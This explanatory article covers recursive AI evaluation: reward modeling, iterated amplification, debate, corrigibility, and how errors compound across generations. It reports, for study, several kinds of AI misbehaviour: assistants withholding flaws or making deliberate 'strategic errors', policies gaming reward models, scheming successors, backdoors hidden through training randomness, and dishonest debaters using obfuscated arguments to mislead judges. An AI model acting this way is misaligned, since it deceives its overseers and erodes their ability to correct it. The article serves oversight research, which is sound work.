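# Error accumulation and trust across levels of recursive AI evaluation

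## What recursive evaluation is and where its errors can enter

Recursive AI evaluation is a way of supervising AI systems in which people judge a system's work with help from other AI systems, and the systems trained this way then help with the next round of judging. Researchers proposed it for work that no person can check alone. It is part of a field called scalable oversight or amplified oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the field's aim as supervision that stays reliable after models reach roughly human-level performance.

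The need for recursive evaluation comes from how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare outputs and pick the better one, and training shifts the model (the policy) toward the kind of output they preferred. The evaluator is whoever or whatever does the judging. The method depends on evaluators judging well, which OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) called its fundamental limitation. Most people can compare two emails, but far fewer can find every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike said that each advance widens the range of tasks AI can do, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays the same.

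### Reward modeling and its recursive form

In reward modeling, a person judges a sample of outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The reward model then scores far more of the policy's outputs than anyone could read. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) based the approach on the assumptions that models can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it.

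If evaluating a task is easier than doing it, a person can train a system to do things the person cannot do. But evaluation is not always easier. Checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can take as much work as finding it, though Leike and colleagues argue that the advantage comes back once the user also asks for an explanation. Another exception, from Leike (2022) in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, is that writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours.

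However, the 2018 paper also lists outcomes that an unaided person can hardly evaluate, such as machine code, a corporate network, or the release of a new gene into an ecosystem. It proposes recursive reward modeling for these cases. The user first trains an agent A₁ by ordinary reward modeling. At step *k*, agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the user evaluate outcomes while the user trains agent Aₖ. To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, for example, the user would rely on an assistant that summarizes the plot, checks the grammar and tracks how the characters develop. For the scheme to scale, the assistant's task has to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge. The user and assistant together also have to check every aspect of the outcome, because training can push any unchecked aspect in an arbitrary direction.

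A small case shows the mechanics. One agent proposes a plan *x*. A second agent names the largest weakness *y* in that plan. The person decides whether *y* really is a weakness and how serious it is, and then judges the plan in that light. Only the judging gets divided here; the first agent still writes the whole plan. Let φ(*x*, *y*) be true when the plan survives the objection. The first agent is then looking for a plan that survives every objection, which in logical notation is

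∃*x* ∀*y* φ(*x*, *y*).

In a single evaluation, the verdict on the weakness trains the assistant and the verdict on the plan trains the policy. If a third agent rebuts the claimed weakness, the formula gains another quantifier (∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z*), which Leike and colleagues take as a sign that deeper recursion can handle harder problems.

### Levels and generations

Writers often use "recursive" for two kinds of repetition, levels and generations, without distinguishing them. A level is a step within a single evaluation that depends on another step, as a critique of a critique depends on the original critique. Adding a level requires no new training. A generation is a full round of training, after which the new system serves as evaluator or assistant in the next round.

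*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) involves both levels and generations. A model summarized chunks of a novel, then summarized those summaries, and so on through successive levels until one summary covered the book. People judged the higher summaries against the lower ones instead of reading the book, which the researchers estimated would have made each data point more than 50 times as expensive. The team also produced successive generations of the model by retraining it on fresh human comparisons, typically using the best model so far to write the lower summaries for new training data. About 5% of the book summaries matched the quality of human ones, and many left out important details.

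A person who doubts a fact in the final summary can trace it down the tree to the original page, but an error passed from one generation of models to the next is stored in a model's weights and can't be traced that way. The project also had a problem that involved both kinds of repetition. Each model had trained on lower-level summaries written by a different model, so its own summaries were unfamiliar input to it, and the mismatch grew worse higher in the tree. Wu and colleagues did not measure how much harm this did, but they found that more training on the lowest-level summaries generally led to better-rated summaries one level up.

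In the 2018 scheme the two repetitions coincide, because each agent is both a narrower helper and an earlier product of training. Later accounts emphasize one or the other. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, describes a succession of generations in which agent A helps the user judge the more powerful agent B, and B then helps judge C. Leike's 2022 essay emphasizes levels. People judge each assistance task separately before they judge the larger task with its help, so a person looks at every kind of step. In BlueDot's version, the person does a smaller share of the work each round and has to trust the agents for the rest.

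### One judgment through three generations

Errors can enter at five points: the base evaluator's judgment, an assistant's help, the evaluator's use of that help, the reward model's imitation of the evaluator, and the policy's search for outputs that the reward model overrates. In a hypothetical case that illustrates all five, a hospital wants an AI system to write plans for moving patient records to new software, and a manager there will judge the plans.

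In the first generation she reads short plans without help, which makes her the base evaluator. She likes plans with a clear timetable and does not notice that none of them includes a test of the backups. Lapses like hers are common. The human evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) had trouble detecting contradictions and subtle biases, skimmed or matched keywords, and increasingly rewarded answers for seeming informative overall. According to Leike's essay, two labelers agreed only around 70–80% of the time on OpenAI's own labeling tasks.

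The reward model then learns imperfectly from her verdicts. In Atari games, researchers can measure the error because the true score is known. In results that Leike and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, reward models trained on human preferences tracked the true score well in games such as Beamrider and Hero, but badly in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. Hospital plans have no built-in score, so nobody would see such a mismatch.

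Training now pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model rates highly, even by mistake. In one of the Atari games, researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's predicted score climbed while its actual score collapsed. Gao and colleagues studied the effect more systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained a policy against an imitation of it. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose at first and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the stretch in which true reward falls as predicted reward rises. So a reward model that is accurate on typical plans can still fail badly, because training pushes the policy toward the unusual plans that the model misjudges.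 In the hospital example, training pushes the plans toward very fine timetables.

The second generation of models writes longer plans, and the manager gets an assistant, a first-generation model further trained to name the largest weakness in a plan. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that people looking for flaws in summaries found about 50% more of them when they had model-written critiques. But the hospital's assistant learned which objections to raise from the manager's own verdicts. It raises objections about the timetable, because she found those helpful, and none about the backups.

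She may also misuse good help or rely too readily on bad help. Bowman and colleagues gave people difficult exam questions and a chat assistant that was often wrong. Unaided people and the assistant alone each scored 57%, and together they scored 75%. Average confidence rose more than accuracy, from 54% to 80%, and some participants accepted false claims that sounded plausible. The experiment was small (four people, 100 questions in each condition), and the researchers had dropped one participant who did far better than the rest without help. Still, it shows that assistance can improve people's judgments while weakening their sense of when those judgments are wrong.

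By the third generation, the plans run to hundreds of pages. The manager reads a summary and a list of objections, both written by second-generation models, and neither mentions the missing backup test. Errors can again enter at all five points, and the material she uses to judge the plans now repeats her original oversight. In a 2022 statement, OpenAI warned of this kind of problem, saying that AI assistance could amplify even subtle biases in the assistant.

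If the second-generation assistant had instead raised the backups even once, and she had agreed, the new reward model could have learned to penalize the omission, and later plans might all have included the test. In 2018, Leike and colleagues did not know whether a narrow agent's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next agent, or whether training could dampen them, for instance by using several assistants at once or agents trained to look for errors.

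### Random, shared and strategic errors

How much extra evaluators help depends on whether their errors are random (independent of one another) or shared (made by several evaluators together). If each evaluator is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is right about 84% of the time and a majority vote of eleven about 97%. If all the evaluators get the same 10% of cases wrong, adding more of them cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 90%.

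Models can share many of the same errors. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes a self-play study in which a model judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, which alone would have suggested steady progress, while accuracy on hidden answers stayed at 0.20. Judges from other model families and a strict panel of three judges accepted many of the same wrong answers.

People who rely on the same assistant might come to share its errors. Figures from Bowman and colleagues allow a rough check. On exam questions, pooling four people's answers in a confidence-weighted vote added about nine points without the assistant and under three with it, as one would expect if the assistant had given everyone the same wrong ideas. On a second task, timed questions about a long story, voting added little without the assistant and about nine points with it. Participants in that task could search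 the story to check the assistant's claims, which may explain the difference between the tasks, but with groups this small it may also be noise.

Strategic errors are mistakes that a misaligned assistant makes on purpose, where they serve its aim or where nobody is likely to look. An error rate measured on ordinary cases is a poor guide to how often they occur, because they do not fall on those cases. Leike's essay gives an example from AI research, where someone can plant a hidden backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training. A reviewer who does not know about that trick will find nothing wrong in the training code.

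The distinction between accuracy and alignment matters for strategic errors. A judgment is accurate if it fits the facts, while alignment concerns what a system does with its abilities. Under a test from Bowman and colleagues, a model is capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as fine-tuning on some good examples, gets it to perform well. It is misaligned if it has that capability but still does poorly when simply asked. An assistant that cannot see that the backup test is missing lacks accuracy, whereas one that could flag the omission but doesn't is misaligned, and the manager hears nothing about the problem in either case.

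Saunders and colleagues compared how well a model could recognize a flawed answer with how well it could state the flaw. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their ability to state flaws showed no clear trend of catching up with their ability to recognize them, which suggests that they still had relevant knowledge that did not appear in their critiques. Leike called the gap surprisingly small but worried that it did not shrink as models grew. The gap does not prove that models withhold flaws intentionally, since a model may be unable to put into words what it can detect. Whether assistants have to be aligned for recursive evaluation to work is a separate dispute.

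There are three views on how repeated evaluation affects these errors. The first is that reliability can carry up the chain. If every judging task is easier than the task it serves, and training keeps the errors of each step within bounds, then confidence in the first evaluator extends to the last system by an argument similar to proof by induction. The second view is that errors compound, because each generation inherits the mistakes of the one before and adds its own faster than the assistants can find them. The third is that a chain working only on its own products can preserve or lose information about its target but cannot add any, so any real improvement has to come from outside information. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) gives a short information-theoretic argument for this third view.

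## The view that reliability can be carried from one level to the next

Supporters of this view argue that a person with enough AI help can judge a system slightly more capable than the helpers, that training on those judgments produces a better helper, and that the cycle can repeat. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving, then researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, set out the main versions of the argument in 2017 and 2018. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) made AI-assisted oversight part of Google DeepMind's plan for systems that outperform their overseers.

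### The argument as an induction

To prove by induction that a statement holds for every whole number, mathematicians prove it for the first number, then prove that whenever it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. Leike and colleagues compared recursive reward modeling to such a proof, provided that something bounds the accumulation of errors and that reward modeling produces aligned agents.

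1. The base evaluator is trustworthy on the questions it judges without help.
2. If system *n* is trustworthy, a person who works with several copies of it and takes more time can correctly judge system *n* + 1, and training on those judgments makes system *n* + 1 trustworthy as well.
3. So every system in the chain is trustworthy.

The second statement, the inductive step, is plausible because the evaluator has more resources than the system it evaluates. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a person checking a legal contract several thousand pages long only has to judge the few lines that a second system picks out as flawed.

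The step also requires each system to be only slightly stronger than the last. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities will not make large sudden jumps while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. The assumption does not limit how fast progress goes in calendar time. If it holds, developers can test their methods on each generation and plan only for the next few. Their agenda leaves superintelligence and drift in a system's goals to future work, and it adds monitoring and access controls in case training still produces a misaligned model.

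In a more automated version, AI systems do much of the safety research themselves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) starts its analysis from such a program. Copies of Agent N work with human researchers to align Agent N+1, and together they estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (secretly working against its developers). If the estimate is good enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. The plan requires that Agent 0 is not scheming, because no later step would correct for it.

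### What the step has to prove

Let *e*ₙ be the share of judgments that system *n* gets wrong on the tasks it has to judge. An induction that works for any number of systems needs a step of this form:

if *e*ₙ ≤ *e*, then *e*ₙ₊₁ ≤ *e*.

A weaker step might look almost as good:

*e*ₙ₊₁ ≤ *e*ₙ + *d*.

Repeating the weaker step *n* times only guarantees that *e*ₙ ≤ *e*₀ + *nd*. If the base evaluator is wrong 2% of the time and each step can add one percentage point, the error rate could reach 12% after ten steps and 50% after 48, at which point a yes-or-no verdict may be no better than a coin toss. The errors might not grow that much, but the argument no longer rules it out.

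Training nearly always adds some error, because a model imitates its teacher imperfectly. If training can add up to *d*, the assisted evaluator must first bring the error down to *e* − *d* to stay within the limit *e*. With a limit of 5% and up to two points added by training, assisted judgments can be wrong at most 3% of the time. The evaluator also has to reach that rate on harder tasks than the ones that produced the 5%. Asking several copies of the model the same question is one way to recover accuracy, provided their errors are independent.

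Confidence in a chain of AI systems can also fall with each handover from one system to the next. Suppose each handover is 99% likely to be sound, given that all the earlier ones were. Then a chain of ten is about 90% likely to be sound throughout, and a chain of fifty about 60%. To extend the chain indefinitely without losing confidence in it, developers would need some way to detect and repair a bad handover later.

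### Amplification and distillation

The most fully worked-out version of the step is iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested on small problems. It involves a human expert, H, and a model in training, X. In amplification, H answers a question with the help of several copies of X. Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for this team. In distillation, training teaches a single copy of X to give the team's answer directly. The critical post *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* condenses the whole scheme to one line, with A[n] for the model after *n* rounds:

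A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])).

Suppose the question is which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. H asks one copy of X to compare how useful the designs are, another to compare their costs, and a third to look for risks. H then weighs the answers, which involves value judgments such as how much risk the city should accept. X trains on the original question and the team's final answer, so it learns to answer in one step what took the team several. In the next round, H can hand out harder subquestions, because each copy can now do what the whole team did before.

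At the start, X answers at random, so the team is no better than H alone. X first learns the easy questions that H can answer without help. X's answers to those questions let H answer slightly harder ones, which X learns next. If every question splits into three, ten rounds correspond to a tree with 59,049 questions at the bottom. Christiano and colleagues describe the intended result as a model that approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H.

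The division of labor does not have to be efficient, because the answers of ten copies working together are worth learning from even if they are only slightly better than one copy's. The copies can also work one after another, and according to Christiano and colleagues they avoid the office politics of human teams. But H has to stay involved, because no outside score defines a good answer. Only the way H splits questions and combines the replies sets that standard.

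According to a commentary on *ALBA*, an earlier version of Christiano's scheme, the trained model starts out faster than H but no better, and a slower process built from many calls to it uses that speed to make better decisions. One weakness, the commentary notes, is that nobody has defined "better" here, so people have to look at the process and conclude that it ought to improve decisions.

Distillation does not copy the tree of subquestions either. X may find shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. These shortcuts make X useful, but they mean H has checked a procedure that X no longer follows. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant of imitation training in which the amplified team also inspects the model whenever the training target changes.

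### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points or where an item ends up after repeated shuffles. A hand-written algorithm replaced the human. It could split each question into easier ones, but running it as a recursive program would have been inefficient on every task.

The shuffling task shows how the training built up. A fixed shuffle moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the task is to find where a given item lands after up to 63 repetitions. For 32 repetitions, the algorithm uses X to find where the item lands after 16, then where an item starting from there lands after another 16. It can look up the effect of a single shuffle, so it needs no help from X with two or three repetitions. X learns those first, then four to seven, then eight to fifteen, and so on through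 five levels of difficulty.

The researchers compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model trains on the correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown and about twice the computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification called the splitting algorithm only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. It needed so few calls because a second model learned to imitate the splitting and then produced most of the training data.

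The results also show a small loss of accuracy at each level. X was always less accurate than the team it imitated. When the team answered questions one level deeper, it was slightly less accurate than X had been on the previous level, because it needed several correct subanswers at once. If each of two subanswers is right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right about 98% of the time. Amplification let X answer harder questions with slightly lower accuracy, which resembles the weaker step with its added *d*. With only five levels, the losses stayed small.

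The setup also helped limit errors. The algorithm's simplest questions, such as whether two points are connected, always got the correct answer immediately, so reliable information entered at every level. For shortest paths, the algorithm also checked that a proposed next point was adjacent to the current one, and when two candidates passed, it chose the closer one. Few real tasks come with such immediate and reliable look-ups.

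These early experiments used small models trained from scratch, with vocabularies of 10 to 30 symbols. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the results gave no evidence about whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn messier ways of doing so. The experiments did show that a model can learn steadily from a moving target without an outside score. For language models, *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) cites earlier work as evidence that reasoning models can learn to split tasks into parts that a human-level AI can solve.

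### Debate and learning from weaker supervisors

Irving's version leaves the judge as weak as before but makes the helper as strong as the policy by using the same model for both. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two copies of one model argue before a human judge and each tries to expose flaws in the other's case. In an idealized mathematical setting, debate lets a judge with limited time settle problems in the class PSPACE, which includes problems the judge probably could never solve alone. The judge follows only one path through an exponentially large tree of possible arguments, but good debaters consider the whole tree when choosing what to argue.

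Debate works only if it is harder to get away with a lie than to refute one. The original theory also assumed that the honest debater could run an exponential amount of computation, which no real system can do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps (one that grows manageably with the size of the problem), even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. This improves the theory, but real models and human judges may not meet its assumptions. The 2018 proposal also warned that training could be unsafe even if the resulting debaters were aligned. In the induction, each system must get through its own training safely before it can serve as the next overseer.

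Another approach keeps the weak supervision and relies on the stronger model to learn more than its supervisor knew. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls this hypothesis weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's noisy labels outperforms the weaker model. If this were dependable, training could add accuracy instead of losing it, and the induction would become much easier. Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty is that nobody yet has a theory of how to design training that guarantees the desired generalization.

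### Corrigibility as a basin of attraction

Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017) offers a reason to think that small flaws in a system's aims might shrink as the chain goes on. He calls a system corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes, and stay informed and in control. He argues that corrigibility has a basin of attraction, meaning that systems that start close enough to it tend to move toward it, as a marble in a bowl rolls toward the bottom.

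Christiano argues that most agents would build successors that share their own preferences. If such an agent has a slightly distorted version of its overseer's preferences, it passes the distortion on, and the next agent may distort it further. A corrigible agent wants its successors to share the overseer's preferences. Even if it understands them imperfectly, it knows that the overseer would want it to understand them better, so it tries to correct the distortion in itself and in its successors. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small sideways step does no harm, rather than along a balance beam.

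In the inductive argument, small drifts in a system's aims would then no longer add up. Only a drift large enough to destroy corrigibility would matter, so each generation would either pass or fail. Christiano presents this as part of why it is coherent to treat good intent as something that amplification preserves.

The argument covers a system's aims but not gaps in its knowledge. In the hospital example, a corrigible assistant that wrongly concluded the manager cares only about timetables would want her to correct it. But if neither she nor the assistant knew that an untested backup could fail, corrigibility would not help them find out.

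It also matters why a system accepts correction. Christiano describes a system that switches off because its overseer currently wants it to. A system that cooperates only because it shares its overseer's long-term values could become an adversary if their values diverged slightly, and it would not stay in the basin.

Christiano expects the right kind of corrigibility to be fairly easy to learn, because predicting that people dislike deception is simpler than planning a deception, and smarter systems should predict it better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, doubts that this corrigibility would last. He argues that a system might seem corrigible while it was less capable than people, then behave in unforeseen ways once it reconsidered the same principle at a higher level of intelligence. Christiano answers that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, rather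 than being a rule it could reconsider.

The essay contains no experiment to decide between them. Christiano concedes that learned corrigibility does not protect against unreliable behavior on unusual inputs, and he calls his account simplified and "not at all formal". The account is best read as a testable hypothesis about what happens when slightly flawed systems train their successors.

### Leike's reasons for optimism

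Leike's argument in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* depends less on reliability carrying over indefinitely. Of his five reasons for optimism, his modest goal changes the induction most. Researchers need only an AI system that can speed up alignment research, and recursive reward modeling has to scale just far enough to supervise a lot of that work. A short chain can tolerate the weaker inductive step, in which error may grow slightly at each level. If the first evaluator errs 2% of the time and each step adds at most one percentage point, the error rate after five steps is 7% or less.

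Such a system could also be narrower than a general agent. It would not need internet access, long-term goals or a persistent memory, and people would discard any work they could not rigorously evaluate. Leike writes that its most urgent job would be to make its successor more aligned than itself. That is more than the induction requires, since a chain can continue indefinitely if each system is no worse than the last.

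Leike expects people to keep up because evaluation is usually easier than production. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. In one experiment, two review committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, which Leike takes as evidence of a meaningful signal. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of papers would agree about 63% of the time, and agreement does not show that either committee was right. Leike acknowledges that work designed to mislead may be much harder to check, and that reviewing code without running it could take more effort than rewriting it.

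Two further reasons concern language models. Leike expects them to become good enough to do useful alignment research, much of which is reading and writing text. They also start out knowing a lot about what people want, and modest amounts of feedback had already changed their behavior substantially. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, about 50,000 human comparisons raised preference scores as much as making the model more than 100 times larger would have.

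But that prior knowledge weakens one argument for amplification. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, amplification ensures alignment because every capability and behavior of the stronger system originates in human supervision. This was roughly true of the 2018 models, which began by answering at random. A language model starts with habits from its training text that no evaluator approved, so approving every later step does not account for all of its behavior.

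The remaining reason is that researchers can iterate. Once they have a working system and a measure of progress, they can find mistakes and improve the system step by step, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Leike expected models to eventually fool their human evaluators, and he warned that success with systems less capable than people might not carry over to more capable ones. He therefore wanted people to keep evaluating systems after deployment and to avoid relying on unchecked generalization.

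### Premises that evidence could refute

The case for carrying reliability upward rests on six premises.

1. People judge the simplest questions accurately, and their mistakes are not systematic. Consistent errors that remain when people have plenty of time and no pressure would count against this. Shah and colleagues accept that people may be biased even on fairly simple questions, and suggest modeling the bias to correct for it. If an AI system starts the chain, it must also not be scheming.

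2. People can break hard judgments into easier ones, so that a person coordinating several copies of a model outperforms a single copy. An important class of tasks where no such breakdown helps would refute this for those tasks. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports one unfavorable result. CriticGPT, a model trained to find errors in code, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform the model alone.

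3. Judging remains easier than producing, even when the producer is trying to mislead. To test this, researchers could plant hidden flaws in difficult work and measure whether assisted evaluators find them with less effort than it would take to redo the work. If the advantage disappears as models improve, the premise fails.

4. Each generation is only slightly stronger than its overseer. A sudden jump in general ability without a matching jump in computing power or research effort would contradict this. So would a sharp rise in the assisted overseer's error rate between one generation and the next.

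5. Training preserves what the evaluation established. This premise fails if trained systems are repeatedly less accurate or less honest than the assisted evaluators who taught them, and the next round of assistance does not recover the loss.

6. Small flaws in a system's aims shrink when it helps to train its successors. Researchers could give a model a mild, known flaw, let it help train several generations, and measure the flaw each time. Flaws that persisted or grew would be evidence against Christiano's basin, and experiments on whether models pass on their traits bear on this directly.

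## The view that errors grow faster than recursion can correct them

People who hold this view can accept that an assistant helps an evaluator once, but they doubt the inductive step. A flaw too small to notice in one system may matter a great deal when thousands of copies of it work together, train a successor and start again. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument against Christiano's amplification scheme in 2018. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published his critique with Christiano's replies inserted point by point.

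### Sound parts and an unsound whole

Yudkowsky starts from the premise, which he expects Christiano to share, that a system built from well-meaning parts can still behave badly. He adapts the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating symbols, and the room as a whole holds a conversation in Chinese. Because the person does not understand the conversation, their taste in food does not affect what the room orders at a restaurant. Similarly, good people could run a computer program by hand without any of them knowing what it does. Letting them change a symbol when they saw fit would not help, because they could not tell which symbols served a bad end.

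Christiano had described to Yudkowsky a version of amplification in which each worker lives for one day, passes messages along and never sees the whole problem. Yudkowsky asks how workers who can each learn algebra in a day would invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that takes a good grasp of calculus to understand. If no worker understands the method, none can judge whether the team is using it for good or ill. The team might also run a search for whatever wins its members' approval. If that search became smarter than the members, Yudkowsky would expect it to manipulate them.

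Christiano replies that he never claimed that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thinks misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimization, so he wants to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization internally, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing any, and repeat. He agrees that if aligned agents end up carrying out an unaligned search, "we're back to square one". He thinks whether a team can become more capable without such a search depends on how far people can divide up cognitive work, and he proposed experiments on simple tasks where his intuitions and Yudkowsky's differ. If he is right, each round has to keep the team free of harmful optimization, which is harder to measure than an error rate.

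Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which Christiano offered as a model for amplification. AlphaGo searches ahead from a position, a network learns to predict the result of the search, and the next search uses the improved network. Yudkowsky says this stays on course because the rules of Go determine who won. He imagines a network whose moves improve somewhat when it runs for longer, and a second network that learns to jump straight to the first one's later conclusions. With no outside score, the pair can only reach the conclusions the first network would eventually have reached alone. Christiano accepts the same limit for amplification, which he says cannot beat letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expects people would eventually reach good enough answers.

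### Imitation that is almost exact

Yudkowsky was most interested in the idea that a model might learn by imitating people exactly, because this would avoid what he calls the X-and-only-X problem. For example, developers can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out cellphone signals. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would have no such hidden behavior.

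If the copy is slightly wrong, the amount of this protection that survives depends on the kind of error. Yudkowsky thinks most of it remains if the copy behaves exactly like Christiano but is five IQ points less intelligent. If the copy's outputs differ from the original's by a small numerical distance, he expects the protection to disappear quickly, because a clever adversary could choose where the differences fall. If a human examiner cannot tell the copy from a person, that guarantees nothing about properties the examiner cannot detect. A figure such as "99% accurate" does not show whether the copy kept the property that matters. The scheme also needs a second generation of copies, which imitate teams made of the first, and Yudkowsky wanted evidence that both generations would keep the goodness of the original people.

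Yudkowsky gives some arithmetic for a hostile imitator. Suppose a very large team exchanges a quadrillion messages, and the imitator tries to replace a billion of them with messages of its choice, with a one-in-a-million chance of success each time. Any single message is almost certainly genuine, but about a thousand corrupted ones get through every time the team runs. Each comparison with a real person shifts the odds against the imitator by only about one part in a million. He estimates that developers would need about 14 million comparisons, each taking a person a day, to rule out every such imitator among a million candidates.

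Christiano guesses that a cleverer test would need only a small, fixed number of samples for each bad imitator, though he gives no derivation. He had also become pessimistic about this way of filtering candidates. His main reply is that his plan relies on two other tools instead of perfect imitation, which he considers implausible. The first is informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer that can see into a weaker system's reasoning detects when the system has chosen an action for a harmful side effect. The second would find situations where a system is likely to behave badly, or establish that it won't. An imperfect copy could then make many ordinary mistakes without becoming dangerous. Christiano calls both tools hard to build and says proof that either was impossible would largely convince him he was doomed.

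Yudkowsky also argued that imitating people very closely takes more ability than outperforming them, so a system able to do it would already be dangerously powerful. Language models have weakened this argument because they learned to write convincingly like people while still lacking many human abilities. His question about which properties a close copy keeps is still open, and Christiano's answer depends on tools that did not exist in 2018.

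### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate seems to avoid part of this problem, because a critic only has to find one flaw in a bad argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems before judges who knew less physics. Dishonest debaters evaded questions and used words ambiguously, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. But they found no fix for a third tactic, the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters might know that the conclusion was false without either knowing which step was wrong.

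Such arguments are easy to construct. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that nobody can settle and that has about a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody knows which. The debater then does the same for each of them, which gives four statements, again with one false. After seven rounds there are 128 statements, each more than 99% likely to be true, and a critic who challenges one at random will almost always pick a true one.

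Now compare two arguments of 100 steps, all of which have to hold. In the honest argument every step is true, but the judge is not an expert and can be only 99% sure of each. In the dishonest argument one step is false, and nobody knows which, so each step again looks 99% credible. If the judge treats the doubts as independent, the chance that all 100 steps hold is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The judge gives both arguments a 37% chance of being right, though one conclusion is true and the other false. Checking ten steps at random would expose the dishonest argument only one time in ten. To be 95% sure of the honest one, the judge would need about 99.95% confidence in every step. Barnes and Christiano found the same problem in their honest physics arguments, where the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

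The honest debater may have good grounds for rejecting a conclusion without being able to find the flaw in the argument for it. For example, a fast test can show that a huge number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has no factor below some point and none above it, and the honest debater would have to factor the number to say which half of the claim is wrong. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, since a judge could learn that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. The physics cases worried them more, because an expert's distrust of an argument may come from having solved many similar problems, which is hard to justify to a layperson.

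This undercuts the idealized result for debate, which assumed debaters with unlimited computation. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with realistic debaters, a judge can essentially trust only arguments that the debaters have the resources to check or that can survive a few errors. Amplification has a similar problem when the person splits a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer. The resulting tree of subquestions can look just like a good one until someone expands all of it.

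Still, the evidence came from people debating physics questions, and the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the hidden flaws. The experiments show that the tactic works for people, but not how often trained models would use it or how well trained critics would resist it.

### A critic who does not have to find the flaw

The doubly-efficient debate protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids obfuscation by dropping recursion and requiring debaters to write out the full argument, which gives up much of the saving that made debate attractive. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) keeps the recursion and changes the critic's job. One debater, the prover (Alice), makes the argument, and the other, the estimator (Bob), only estimates how likely each part is to be true.

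1. Alice answers the main yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including which combinations of them are likely to be true together.
4. The protocol draws a random set of answers from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the claim above. On average, Alice gains if Bob's new probabilities differ from his old one in the direction she named, and loses if they differ in the other direction.
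5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats with larger stakes. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can defend his low probability for the main claim without finding the false subclaim. He says that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent with his low probability for the main claim, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. If she then takes a subclaim to the human judge and says Bob was too pessimistic, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero.

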